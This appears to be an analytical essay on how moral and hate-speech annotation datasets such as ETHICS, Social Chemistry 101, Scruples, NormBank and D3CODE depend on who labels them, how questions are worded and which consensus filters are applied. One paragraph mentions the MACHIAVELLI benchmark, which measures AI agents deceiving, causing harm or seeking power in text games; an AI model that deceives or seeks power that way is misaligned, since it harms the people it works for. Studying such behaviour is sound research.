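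Trager and colleagues could measure agreement only for Portuguese. Kappa was above 0.6 for every category and above 0.8 for four, far higher than in the Twitter corpus. But the two annotators had first discussed their disagreements, which raised the scores. Some of the discussion cleared up misunderstandings of the task, which is a good reason to change a label. However, Hoover and colleagues limited this kind of discussion, so the higher figures do not show that the Brazilian students found the task easier or were better trained.

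Having one annotator per language makes the dataset's cultural comparisons hard to interpret. Trager and colleagues report that Italian and English hate speech put more emphasis on degradation, while Portuguese and Persian hate speech more often involved fairness and loyalty. A single Italian student who applied the degradation label readily could produce part of this pattern. The choice of tweets could also contribute, because the Portuguese ones date from the day a Brazilian justice minister publicly resigned, when accusations of betrayal were common.

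The same problem affects the dataset's use as a test. Trager and colleagues asked two language models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini, to label the tweets and scored their answers against the students' labels with F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. The models reached 0.836 at best on hate speech but rarely exceeded 0.35 on moral categories. Trager and colleagues conclude that the models have a limited ability to reflect human moral reasoning. For Italian, the models were compared with only one graduate student, and nobody knows how well a second Italian would have matched that student's labels. The best model's 0.44 for Italian would be quite good if two Italians scored only 0.5 against each other.

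### Detailed profiles of a few people

A detailed profile of the labellers lets readers know whose judgement they are using. For example, anyone who builds a moral direction from the Twitter corpus can say that its labels came mainly from liberal students at one Californian university.

Explaining the labels is harder. The Twitter corpus has only two conservative annotators, too few for their individual habits to average out, so it can't show whether conservatives read tweets differently. In MFTCXplain, the only Persian annotator differs from the only Italian one in language, upbringing and probably much else, so even a detailed survey couldn't show which difference affected the labels. The Reddit votes behind ETHICS average over many individuals, but nobody can sort the voters by age, religion or politics.

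A few basic facts about several hundred annotators would probably be more useful than either. They would also be safer to publish. When a dataset has only one Persian annotator, colleagues could easily recognise that person's profile, which includes their religion, income and scores for traits such as narcissism.

### Language models as labellers

Researchers have turned to language models for labelling at very large scale. MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Alexander Pan and colleagues released in 2023, consists of 134 text-based adventure games and measures how far AI agents deceive, cause harm or seek power while trying to win. People wrote the games, but GPT-4 labelled the more than half a million scenes in them. Pan and colleagues reported that GPT-4's labels were closer to experts' labels than crowdworkers' were.

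That is a good reason to prefer the model if the experts were right. It is usually clear from the text whether a character gets injured, but less clear whether a flattering half-truth counts as manipulation. Crowdworkers who disagreed with the experts about the half-truth may have had a different opinion rather than made a mistake. In such cases, the labels reflect the views of a few experts, as reproduced by GPT-4.

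Using one model also loses much of the benefit of averaging over many annotators. If GPT-4 labels every scene with a compliment as manipulative, any direction computed from the labels is likely to include that bias. Labelling the scenes again with GPT-4 would mostly repeat it.

### Approving what a model wrote

Yu and colleagues had gpt-5-mini write new vignettes, bringing the total to between 216 and 242 in each of six categories (the five foundations and social norms). The resulting set has 1,325 vignettes and the original collection has only about 130, so the model wrote roughly nine-tenths of the set or more.

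Yu and colleagues asked the model for 120 one-sentence vignettes of emotional harm, 12 for each of ten everyday settings. To keep emotional harm separate from authority and loyalty, they excluded hierarchies and group rivalry. They also told the model to avoid family and close friends, and not to make people targets because of protected attributes. In the original vignettes, people mock an amputee, a cancer patient and a woman's weight. In the new examples that Yu and colleagues print, the victims include someone who drops a phone and someone who fumbles with groceries. Because of the prompt's instructions, the expanded category may lean towards petty rudeness to strangers.

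Human experts reviewed every new vignette for clarity and a correct label. In a separate test, 39 people, mainly doctoral students in computer science and psychology, rated how wrong the acts in old and new vignettes were, from 1 to 5. The old vignettes averaged 3.45 and the new ones 3.31, a difference within the margin of about 0.3 that Yu and colleagues treated as negligible. This is fairly good evidence that the new acts seem about as wrong as the old ones. Unlike Clifford's respondents, these raters did not say why an act was wrong, so the evidence that a new vignette belongs under care rather than loyalty comes from the model and the experts.

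"Annotator population" is an awkward term for such a dataset, because the people involved did not choose most of the content. Reviewers can reject bad vignettes but are less likely to notice missing ones. A reviewer who thinks relatives make the cruellest remarks would find no remarks from relatives in the emotional-harm set, because the prompt excluded them.

Reviewers may also defer to the model. Elsewhere in their study, Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 describe patterns inside the models and link them to foundations. Three psychology experts and two computer science students checked the results and corrected about 8% of them. The reviewers clearly didn't accept every answer, but they might have disagreed more often if they had written their own first. Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara tested this influence in a 2025 experiment with 410 annotators. Those who saw a model's suggestions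 on subjective tasks often adopted them, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. They also felt more confident but worked no faster.

Readers therefore need to know which model wrote the items, what its prompt ruled out and how many items the reviewers rejected or changed, as well as the reviewers' age and politics. A high rejection rate would suggest that the reviewers' views had a real effect on the dataset.

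### Crowdworkers who use models

People hired to label data may also use a language model without the researchers' knowledge. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on the workers' keystrokes and a classifier trained to detect machine-written text.

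Fewer workers may use a model for simple labelling, such as ticking "rude", than for writing a summary, which takes longer. Writing rules or stories is closer to the summary task in the experiment. Social Chemistry 101, ETHICS and Moral Stories all appeared before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so workers' use of models is mainly a problem for newer datasets.

In a follow-up study on another crowdworking platform, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used a language model for a similar task. Asking workers not to use one and disabling copy and paste cut the rate by about half. The model-assisted summaries were good but unusually alike. In a moral dataset, that similarity could be mistaken for agreement between people.

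## What annotators were asked and which answers were kept

Four workers with the same opinion of running a blender at 5am could give different answers if each worked on a different dataset. For Social Chemistry 101, the first writes that it's rude. For ETHICS, the second would probably label it "not wrong", because ETHICS reserved the other label for clear wrongs. For Scruples, the third has to decide whether it is less ethical than another act, so the answer depends on whether that act is returning a lost wallet or keeping one. For NormBank, the fourth might describe a setting where it is expected, such as an airport smoothie bar.

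The labels in a moral dataset therefore depend on the question as well as on who answered it. They also depend on which items researchers kept, because researchers often discard those on which workers disagreed.

### Four questions about conduct

Forbes and colleagues asked the workers on Social Chemistry 101 to write each rule as if for a five-year-old, so that it would state a simple, general expectation. Given a situation about not wanting to take college entrance tests, a worker could write that it's normal for exams to cause stress, but could not cite research on sleep and test scores. Each rule also had to apply beyond the situation that prompted it, so one about refusing to share macaroni cheese with a younger brother was too specific.

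This wording allows rules about manners, kindness and common prudence, which adults teach small children. It also allows rules to conflict, because a worker could write several about one situation. The sample rules for punching a friend who stole include both that injuring people is unacceptable and that wanting revenge is OK. The wording tends to exclude rules that weigh one consideration against another, since few people explain to a five-year-old when a doctor may break a patient's confidence.

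The workers who then labelled the rules had to record the judgement each rule expressed instead of their own, so even an opponent of abortion would label the rule "It's okay to have an abortion" as OK. The instruction seems to have worked, because on the 400 rules that were each labelled by 50 people, the recorded judgements hardly varied with workers' backgrounds. The workers' estimates of how many people would agree with a rule varied slightly with five of the eight characteristics tested.

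For the everyday scenarios in ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues asked workers to write one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does something that is not clearly wrong. The second category therefore includes minor faults and disputed cases, along with acts of kindness and acts of no moral interest. A worker who considers white lies slightly wrong has no label for that view.

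Other parts of ETHICS use different questions. In the part about duty, workers wrote reasonable and unreasonable excuses for not doing what someone asked, such as walking the dog. It is reasonable to say that the dog had a walk half an hour ago, but not that the neighbours don't walk theirs. In the part about virtue, workers named a character trait shown in a scenario, such as politeness in someone who holds a lift door. This task is closer to describing a person than to judging an act.

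The question about pleasantness has even less to do with right and wrong. In one worked example, an unexpected letter from an old friend ranks above the weekly newspaper, which ranks above finding only advertisements. Workers answered on behalf of a typical American, so their answers reflect tastes they believe most Americans share rather than their own. The question also covers only the main character's experience, so a successful theft could rank above an honest loss.

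Lourie and colleagues asked the Scruples workers to choose the less ethical of two randomly paired actions. Comparing two actions is easier than placing each on a scale, and it can capture differences of degree that "wrong" and "not wrong" hide. But the published scores have only two options, so even when both actions are harmless, one has to be labelled less ethical. The label therefore doesn't show whether either action was wrong.

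For the Reddit posts in the same dataset, voters judged which people were at fault. In one post, the writer tells a door-to-door salesman "Sorry, not interested" and closes the door before he can speak. All seven votes went to the code meaning that someone else was at fault, so the dataset records the salesman as in the wrong. A separate code means that nobody is at fault, but people answering "Am I the Asshole?" are mainly judging the person who asked, so the voters may have meant only that closing the door was fine.

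Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) avoided moral vocabulary in *NORMBANK*. They gave workers a setting and a behaviour and asked for circumstances in which the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. For example, spitting at a dentist's office is unexpected from the dentist or from a patient who is checking in. Workers earned a bonus for every condition they added, which rewarded elaborate circumstances over typical ones.

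This wording suits conduct that depends on roles, and it spares workers from deciding what is right. But "expected" can mean required by duty or just very likely, and "unexpected" can mean taboo or just rare. Giving a kidney to a stranger and stealing one could both be labelled unexpected. Ziems and colleagues insist that their norms describe behaviour and should not be used as advice, and users must agree to this before they receive the data.

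### Opinions and guidelines

These datasets also differ in their texts and workers, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of wording. Paul Röttger and three co-authors ran a controlled test in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They recruited 60 Mechanical Turk workers in the UK and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Every group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not hateful.

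The first group received a descriptive instruction to say whether they personally felt that a post was hateful and to disregard what others might think. The second received a prescriptive instruction to say whether the post met the criteria for hate speech and to disregard their own feelings, with a link to detailed guidelines. The third group also had to say whether the post met the criteria, but saw only a short definition of hate speech as abusive content that targets a protected group or its members.

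| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal opinion** | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| **Criteria with detailed guidelines** | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| **Criteria with a short definition** | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The third group's result may matter most for moral datasets. These annotators were asked to judge by stated criteria, but the criteria fitted into one sentence, and the group disagreed about as much as the people who gave their opinions. The tweets that divided each group did not differ systematically. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with little guidance tend to apply their own views. If so, researchers who define "wrong" or "unethical" in a line or two are probably still collecting opinions.

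The gap between the groups would probably be smaller on ordinary tweets. Röttger and colleagues wanted disagreement, so they chose only tweets on which three earlier annotators had split two to one. They measured how much annotators agreed rather than which labels changed, and twenty people who closely follow the same guidelines will agree even if the guidelines are bad.

High agreement under detailed guidelines therefore means that annotators successfully applied somebody else's view. Röttger and colleagues see this as an advantage for some purposes, such as enforcing a company's content policy, because outsiders can read the guidelines and object to them. The disadvantage is that a few people decide what goes into the guidelines, and they may overlook the beliefs of groups they did not consult.

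Röttger and colleagues warn that if researchers neither invite annotators' own opinions nor specify a view for them to apply, nobody can tell what the labels represent. Parts of ETHICS come close to this. Hendrycks and colleagues told workers to write claims that most people would accept and gave them many examples, but workers had no survey results to consult. The labels therefore reflect what each worker thought most people believed. A worker who wrongly assumed that most people shared their view could follow the instructions and still supply a personal opinion.

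Even when annotators have detailed guidelines, a published label rarely shows which guideline they relied on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording the relevant guidelines with each label. In the blender example, the record might show whether an annotator applied a guideline about noise or one about consideration for housemates. A later user who rejected one guideline could then find and remove the labels that depended on it.

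### Facts and violations

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether people judge that a rule has been broken as often as they report facts that would break it. One invented rule bars large, badly groomed or aggressive dogs from a block of flats. Some workers looked at photographs of dogs and answered a yes-or-no question about each feature, without being told about the rule. The researchers then applied the rule to these answers, counting any yes as a violation. Other workers read the rule, decided whether each dog violated it, and ticked the features that justified their decision.

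Logically, the two methods should give the same verdicts. Balagopalan and colleagues compared them on the dog rule and three others, which covered office or school clothing, school meals and comments in an online forum. Each test used 2,000 images or comments, and 20 workers judged each item by each method. In all, 3,373 workers from the United States and Canada took part.

Under all four rules, the verdicts derived from features included more violations than those from the other method, by an average of 15 to 20 percentage points for dogs and meals and under 8 points for clothing and comments. The two methods gave significantly different results for 38% of individual meals but only 3.5% of individual comments. Among meals on which at least a fifth of the workers judging features had disagreed with the rest, the figure was 63%.

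Part of the gap could come from how the researchers combined the answers, since a single mistaken yes was enough to count as a violation. If workers wrongly ticked each feature 5% of the time, about 14% of the dogs that didn't break the rule would be labelled as violations. But workers who knew the rule also reported 11 of the 12 features less often. Asking about the features first made no significant difference to the verdicts, which suggests that these workers weren't just matching the features to a verdict they had already given.

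Extra context alone does not explain why these workers answered differently. Balagopalan and colleagues told a third group the purpose of the questions, such as finding out whether a dog would suit small indoor spaces, but didn't mention a rule. This group's answers still differed significantly from those of the workers who judged violations. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible, since wrongly calling a medium-sized dog large could force its owner to move out.

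Classifiers trained on the feature-based labels also predicted more violations than were found by workers who judged violations directly. Training on these labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data.

Balagopalan and colleagues call questions about facts "descriptive", and put both of Röttger's main instructions in that category. In their view, asking whether a post is hateful is asking whether it has a certain feature, even if the annotator has detailed guidelines. Deciding that the post breaks a rule is a further judgement, which people in their experiment made less readily.

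Moral datasets contain both kinds of label. The students who labelled the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus marked whether a tweet expressed a concern such as harm or betrayal, which is a question about features. The ETHICS workers judged whether somebody clearly should not have acted as they did. The experiments suggest that a system using the first kind of label to decide which texts to block would block more than people judging violations would. It is hard to estimate how many more, because the gap was among the smallest for the online comments, the closest of the four to moral datasets, and none of the rules involved a quarrel like those on AITA.

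### The filters

Hendrycks and colleagues applied a different consensus filter to each kind of item in ETHICS.

| Part of ETHICS | Checked by | Kept if |
|---|---|---|
| **Justice, duty and short everyday scenarios** | 5 workers | At least 4 agreed |
| **Character traits** | 3 workers | All 3 agreed |
| **Pleasantness rankings** | 7 workers | A majority agreed with the ranking |
| **Longer everyday scenarios** | Reddit votes | At least 100 votes, with 95% or more for one side |

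To reduce potential bias, they also removed highly political or sexual Reddit posts, even when the voters agreed. This probably kept some prejudice out of the labels, but it also removed subjects on which religious and secular people, or conservatives and liberals, are especially likely to differ. Comparisons of these groups based on the remaining posts may therefore understate their differences.

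One post that passed the Reddit filter comes from an unemployed engineer who has lied to friends and family about having a job. The engineer leaves home in smart clothes every morning and spends most of the day in a library applying for work. The dataset labels this as clearly wrong, which means at least 95% of the counted votes went against the engineer. The counting method may partly explain why so few votes were sympathetic.

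Reddit subtracts downvotes from upvotes, and Hendrycks and colleagues treated a negative total for either side as zero. Suppose 160 users think the engineer is in the wrong and 40 disagree. If all 40 upvote a comment defending the engineer and 40 of the others downvote it, its total is zero. The post then appears to have 100% agreement, although a fifth of the users disagreed.

Hendrycks and colleagues separately released about 1,000 contested posts, on which each side had between 40% and 60% of the votes. In one, the writer has a girlfriend who wants to leave town but, without discussing it with her, accepts a promotion that means staying for at least ten years. Neither collection includes posts on which 80% of voters took one side. Many ordinary moral disagreements probably have a similar split, with a clear majority and a substantial minority.

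Lourie and colleagues used the reliability program MACE to filter workers, but they kept Scruples pairs regardless of agreement and published the number of votes for each action. If a fifth of workers hold the minority view on a question with two answers, a worker in that minority will agree with a randomly chosen colleague only 20% of the time, and will look less reliable on that question than someone who clicks at random and agrees 50% of the time. But MACE combines evidence from many questions, so one unusual opinion is unlikely to disqualify anyone.

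### What a four-out-of-five rule lets through

To see how the main ETHICS filter treats disagreement, suppose 80% of a large pool of workers would label a scenario "wrong" and 20% would label it "not wrong". If researchers draw five workers at random and the five answer independently, the chance that all five choose "wrong" is 0.8⁵, or 32.8%, and the chance that exactly four do is 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 41.0%. The scenario therefore has a 73.7% chance of passing the filter with the majority's label.

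The scenario can also be kept with the minority's label, if four or five of the workers come from the minority. The chance of this is 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵, or 0.7%. In total, 74.4% of such scenarios are kept, and 99.1% of those carry the majority's label. The figures below come from the same calculation for other divisions of opinion.

| Workers holding the minority view | Scenarios that survive | Survivors with the majority's label |
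|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 97.7% | Over 99.9% |
| **10%** | 91.9% | Over 99.9% |
| **20%** | 74.4% | 99.1% |
| **30%** | 55.9% | 94.5% |
| **40%** | 42.4% | 79.5% |
| **50%** | 37.5% | No majority; chance decides |

The filter hides nearly all of a minority's dissent but keeps most of the scenarios on which the minority dissents. With one worker per scenario, a 20% minority would supply 20% of the labels. After filtering, it supplies less than 1%, although about three-quarters of the disputed scenarios remain. About 44% of those remaining have a unanimous vote. A researcher who saw only the finished dataset could easily conclude that nobody disagreed.

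When opinion is evenly split, 37.5% of scenarios are kept, and the label depends on which workers happened to be available. Researchers could also require the four workers to agree with the person who wrote the scenario. This would halve the number kept, but the label would then depend on who wrote the scenario.

These chance labels should be rare if the writers followed the instruction to choose clear cases. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scenarios split opinion evenly, and the other 900 have 2% dissent. The filter keeps about 37 of the first group and 897 of the second. Evenly split scenarios fall from 10% of the collection to 4%, but those that remain look like cases of near-consensus.

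Requiring three out of three workers to agree removes more items than requiring four out of five. If 20% of workers hold the minority view, only 52% of items are kept, and 98.5% of those have the majority's label. These labels are slightly less reliable than under the four-out-of-five rule, because three votes contain less information than five.

The calculation assumes that the pool of workers resembles the population whose morality the dataset is supposed to record. If 20% of the public hold a view but only 5% of the workers do, nearly 98% of the disputed scenarios pass. The instructions can also raise the pass rate. Workers who are asked to predict what most people think should vote with the majority when they know their own view is unusual, so the instructions help produce the agreement that the filter tests for.

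### When filtering is justified

The usual defence of a consensus filter is that it removes errors and ambiguity. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues treat "I broke into a building" as wrong, but acknowledge that the narrator could be a firefighter on a rescue. If some workers picture a burglar and others a firefighter, their votes will differ even if they share the same moral views. It is sensible to drop scenarios that need more explanation, and also items that people labelled carelessly, since careless labels don't express anyone's view.

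The defence is strongest when annotators apply a standard that the researchers have written down. Disagreement then means somebody misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were unclear. Even so, Röttger and colleagues recommend more than deleting the item. An expert can correct a mistaken label, and researchers can rewrite an unclear guideline, which also improves later labels.

A filter also suits a test of basic knowledge. A model that classified kicking a dog as acceptable would be wrong by almost anyone's standards, and researchers don't need a representative sample to establish that. Hendrycks and colleagues restrict ETHICS to this kind of use, and their datasheet excludes moral dilemmas and subjects on which people substantially disagree. Other researchers can easily overlook this restriction when they use the labels to represent morality in general.

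The defence is weakest when annotators report sincere beliefs or draw on knowledge that others lack. Ziems and colleagues give an example from NormBank. One annotator, probably familiar with Cambodian customs, labelled honouring one's ancestors at the Cambodian New Year as normal for Cambodians. Another, who didn't know the custom, labelled it as unexpected. Among five American workers, the better-informed annotator could easily be outvoted four to one, and the filter would keep the wrong label as the consensus.

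Ziems and colleagues did not use a consensus filter, because they regarded agreement as a poor measure of quality for a subjective task. When they had outside evaluators check a sample of NormBank, a majority of evaluators considered only 55% of the situations fully correct. Some of the other 45% will be customs that the evaluators did not know, and some will be mistakes. Because NormBank leaves the disagreements in, users have to tell the two apart themselves.

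There is some evidence that a model trained only on clear cases is bad at identifying contested ones. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether three models they had trained on ETHICS were less certain about the contested Reddit posts than about the clear ones. Given one post of each kind, the best model was less certain about the contested one 69% of the time, and the other two 58% and 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These were small models from 2020. Their training labels contained no examples of people disagreeing, but Hendrycks and colleagues did not train a comparison model on unfiltered data, so the filter may not be the cause.

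Before discarding an item, researchers could show it again a few weeks later to the workers who dissented. Those who had answered carelessly would often change their answers, while most who had answered from conviction would repeat theirs. Asking dissenters for their reasons would also help researchers decide whether the scenario needs to be clearer, as it does if a worker says "I assumed it was a firefighter" but not if the reason is "I think lying to your family is fine".

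## How much the labels change with the person labelling

A worker may disagree with a label because of a mistake, a personal opinion or a view shared with other people of the same sex, country or religion. Shared views are the biggest problem for a moral dataset, because hiring more people from the same group does not remove them. Several studies have looked for such views by giving the same items to many people and recording who gave which answer.

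### Fifty workers on the same rules

Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers label each of 400 rules of thumb and tested whether the labels varied with the workers' backgrounds. They used regression, which estimates how an answer changes with one characteristic while the others stay fixed. For the first two columns below, workers estimated how many people would agree with a rule and with its judgement of the action, on a five-step scale from "almost no one" to more than 90%. A dash means the relationship was not statistically significant.

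| Characteristic | Expected agreement with the rule | Expected agreement about the action | Cultural pressure the worker feels | Judgement recorded from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Being a woman** | 0.070 | 0.104 | – | – |
| **More urban home** | 0.065 | 0.085 | – | – |
| **Larger household** | 0.059 | 0.080 | – | – |
| **More Democratic home state** | 0.052 | 0.075 | 0.023 | – |
| **More education** | 0.022 | 0.037 | – | 0.025 |
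| **Higher income** | −0.027 | – | – | – |
| **Social class, age** | – | – | – | – |

Each coefficient gives the change in the answer when a characteristic rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how much that characteristic varies among the workers. Because 55% of the workers are women, the difference between a man and a woman is about two standard deviations. The largest coefficient, 0.104, therefore means that women's estimates are about 0.21 higher than men's.

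Forbes and colleagues do not say what units the answers are in. If the units are steps on the five-step scale, women answered about a fifth of a step higher than men. Suppose five men all think 75–90% of people would call running a blender at 5am rude. Of five otherwise similar women, four might agree and one might choose "more than 90%". If the answers were standardised too, a randomly chosen woman would give a higher estimate than a randomly chosen man about 56% of the time, ignoring ties. Either way, knowing a worker's sex barely helps to predict a single label.

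The significance tests probably make these small effects look more certain than they are. The roughly 20,000 sets of labels come from at most 137 people, and Forbes and colleagues describe controls for rules and actions but not for individual workers. A few women who habitually chose the top step could account for part of the difference.

The test also does not cover rule writing, the stage at which workers' own views had the most influence. The researchers did not ask 50 people to write rules for the same situation, so they could not compare what different people wrote.

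### Volunteers from around the world

Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, asked people for their own opinions of 300 situations from Social Chemistry 101. They posted the situations on LabintheWild, a website where unpaid volunteers take part in experiments to learn about themselves, and advertised the study with the question "Could you live with an AI and its morals?" 612 people gave 11,294 ratings on a scale from "very bad" to "very good". The researchers used only situations that the original workers had marked as controversial, so the groups probably differed more than they would have on typical items.

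Santy and colleagues averaged each volunteer group's ratings of each situation, then correlated those averages with the dataset's labels and with the answers given by Delphi, the model trained largely on Social Chemistry. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Grouped by | Closest to Social Chemistry | Furthest from Social Chemistry | Closest to Delphi | Furthest from Delphi |
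|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Country lived in longest** | English-speaking (0.76) | Latin American (0.45) | Baltic (0.72) | Latin American (0.41) |
| **Education** | College (0.74) | Professional school (0.53) | College (0.66) | Professional school, pre-high school (0.46) |
| **Ethnicity (US only)** | White (0.73) | Native American (0.59) | Pacific Islander (0.63) | Black (0.50) |
| **Gender** | Women (0.74) | Non-binary people (0.60) | Men (0.63) | Non-binary people (0.51) |
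| **Age** | 20–30 (0.74) | Over 80 (0.52) | 20–30 (0.66) | Over 80 (0.48) |
| **Religion** | Christian (0.73) | Spiritual (0.61) | Hindu, Jewish, spiritual (0.60) | Christian (0.55) |

Santy and colleagues conclude that the dataset's labels best match the judgements of Western, white, college-educated and younger people, and note that the workers who originally labelled it had similar backgrounds. Delphi's judgements match those of most groups less closely, and it favours particular groups less consistently. Among religious groups, Christians agree most with the dataset and least with Delphi.

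However, the groups differ greatly in size, and this alone lowers the correlations for small groups, because personal quirks average out less when there are fewer ratings. Volunteers from English-speaking countries gave 8,289 ratings, or about 28 per situation. Those from Latin America gave 281, fewer than one per situation.

A standard formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. If one person's rating has reliability *a*, the average of *k* ratings has reliability *ka* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*a*), and its correlation with any other measure is proportional to the square root of that reliability. The English-speaking group's internal agreement was 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If we take this as the reliability of one rating, the average of 28 ratings has a reliability of about 0.97. With only one rating per situation, the group's correlation with the dataset would fall from 0.76 to 0.76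 × √(0.51/0.97), or about 0.55. This is almost the same as the observed correlations for African and Islamic countries (0.54) and Orthodox Europe (0.56).

The gap between white and Black Americans may have the same cause. White volunteers gave about ten ratings per situation and Black volunteers about one and a half. If white volunteers had given as few, their correlation would drop from 0.73 to about 0.61, which is the figure for Black volunteers. The two groups may still differ, but these correlations are poor evidence that they do.

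Group size does not fully explain how closely a group's ratings correlate with the dataset. Volunteers from the "Confucian" group of countries, which includes China, Japan and South Korea, gave only 528 ratings but had a correlation of 0.75, while those from Protestant Europe gave 706 and had a correlation of only 0.65. This is hard to reconcile with a simple divide between the West and everyone else. Men and women gave similar numbers of ratings and had almost the same correlation (0.73 and 0.74), but they sometimes differed sharply on particular situations. For example, women on average rated "telling a woman what to do" as bad, while men rated it as okay.

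After each answer, the website showed the volunteers how the AI and other people from their country had responded, which may also have pulled their later answers towards those responses.

### Relabelling ETHICS in India

Hendrycks and colleagues recruited English-speaking Mechanical Turk workers in India to relabel the short everyday scenarios in the ETHICS test set. Ten workers judged each scenario, and their majority answer, with ties broken at random, matched the published label 93.9% of the time.

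The Indian workers saw only scenarios that had passed the consensus filter. Their answers show that they, too, condemn the kind of conduct that almost every Western worker condemned, but not that people in India and the West share nearly all their moral judgements. The original workers might well have split on questions such as what a grown son owes his parents, and the Indian workers' answers are little evidence of what they think about such questions.

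Majority voting also hides disagreement among the Indian workers. If a quarter of them disagreed with the published label on each scenario, six or more of the ten would still support the label 92.2% of the time, and the vote would be tied 5.8% of the time. If half the ties went each way, the majority would match the label on 95.1% of scenarios. A match rate near 94% is therefore compatible with many individual disagreements.

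The remaining 6.1% is equally weak evidence of a cultural difference. Hendrycks and colleagues take it to suggest some disagreement between cultures in their main discussion, but in an appendix they suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and other misunderstandings. Someone who doesn't know the idiom could read "I pulled my grandfather's leg" as a confession of assault and label it wrong, even if they agree with Americans about teasing and assault.

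The researchers report no comparison with ten new American workers. If those workers had matched the labels 98% of the time, culture or language would have to explain a gap of about four percentage points, but there would be no gap if they had matched 94% of the time. Asking the Indian workers to describe what happened in each disputed scenario would have helped separate misreading from moral disagreement.

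### A Japanese dataset built on the same plan

In *JETHICS*, Takeshita and Rzepka (2025) largely avoided the problem of unfamiliar idioms by collecting new examples in Japanese. Crowdworkers wrote and labelled about 78,000 examples, following the categories in ETHICS. Three or four other workers then checked whether each label was appropriate, and the researchers dropped examples on which the checkers were evenly split. The table gives the checkers' agreement as kappa.

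| Category | Example of the question | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| **Duties of a role** | Should an exam invigilator sing during the exam? | 0.78 |
| **Impartial treatment** | Is being left-handed a reason to ask someone to take minutes? | 0.78 |
| **Everyday morality** | Is it acceptable to throw a stone into a shrine's donation box? | 0.74 |
| **Refusing a request** | Is the lack of a washroom a good reason not to wash your hands? | 0.61 |
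| **What people deserve** | Does admiring the uniform make someone deserve to be a firefighter? | 0.61 |
| **Character traits** | Does ignoring an injured cat show humility? | 0.59 |
| **Well-being** | Is it better when dry air dries your futon or makes you thirsty? | 0.18 |

Takeshita and Rzepka attribute the low figure for well-being to workers applying their own ideas of a good life. That is plausible, but the instructions may also have contributed, because workers answering the corresponding question in ETHICS were asked for a typical American's ranking instead.

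These figures measure how much Japanese workers agreed with one another. They cannot be used to measure how much Japanese and American morals differ, because the two datasets contain different scenarios and neither group labelled the other's. A kappa of 0.74 would be possible whether the two countries agreed on everything or on very little.

Some individual labels do look culturally specific. Two acts labelled unacceptable in the dataset are singing the theme song of Anpanman, a cartoon superhero for young children, at the end of a tearful graduation ceremony, and taking a child to a public bath to practise the flutter kick. GPT-4o labelled both acceptable.

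Yet GPT-4o matched 94.3% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 everyday examples, and some of its errors came from misreading. It marked "shopping without leaving any child in the car in midsummer" as unacceptable, apparently missing the word "without". As with the Indian workers, a mismatch can result from a different norm or a misread sentence. Many Americans might also object to swimming practice in a public bath, but no Americans were asked to judge that example.

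### Offensive comments in 21 countries

None of these studies measured the labellers' moral values. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) measured them for 4,309 people in 21 countries, but asked those people about offensive language instead of conduct. A person may find a joke offensive but think it was permissible to tell, or think a politely worded fraud is wrong but not offensive. The study's design is useful here, but its percentages may not apply to judgements of right and wrong.

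Each participant rated 40 English-language social media comments on a scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Each of the 4,554 comments received ratings from at least three people in each of eight regions. The researchers chose half the comments because earlier annotators had tended to disagree about them, and 40% because they mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion. After rating the comments, participants answered a questionnaire of 36 statements, which scored them from 1 to 5 on each of care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity.

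*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, a companion analysis of the same participants by Davani, Díaz and colleagues, found clear regional differences. Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and the Sinosphere, a group of East Asian countries and Vietnam (both 0.80). The largest gap, 0.39, is less than a third of the typical spread of ratings within a region. The differences remained after the researchers accounted for age, sex or social status, and also when participants had a definition of extremely offensive language, though they were then somewhat smaller.

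Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. Among people from the same country, those who scored one point higher on care rated comments slightly higher, by 0.14 on average. For purity, the difference was 0.05.

Davani and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that moral values matter far more than geography. The 39.5% covers everything that makes one person's ratings generally higher or lower than another's, including a habit of avoiding the ends of a scale. Care can explain only a small part of it. Even if care scores had a standard deviation of a full point, an effect of 0.14 would explain only about 1% of the variance in ratings.

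The comparison between personal and national values is also uncertain. The estimated effect of a country's average care score, 0.27 per point, was not statistically significant, but it was almost twice the estimate for an individual's own score. With only 21 countries, a real effect of that size could easily have failed to reach significance.

The *D3CODE* paper compares geography and moral values more directly, and finds that people from the same region shared a distinct view more often than people with similar moral values did. Davani and colleagues grouped participants by region and also sorted them into six clusters with similar moral values. For each group, they divided the agreement among its members by their agreement with outsiders, so a ratio above 1 means that members agreed more with each other than with everyone else. Six of the eight regions had a ratio significantly above 1,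 the highest being 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa. Only one of the six moral clusters did, although its ratio was the highest of all, at 1.46. Its members gave little weight to purity and moderate weight to the other values.

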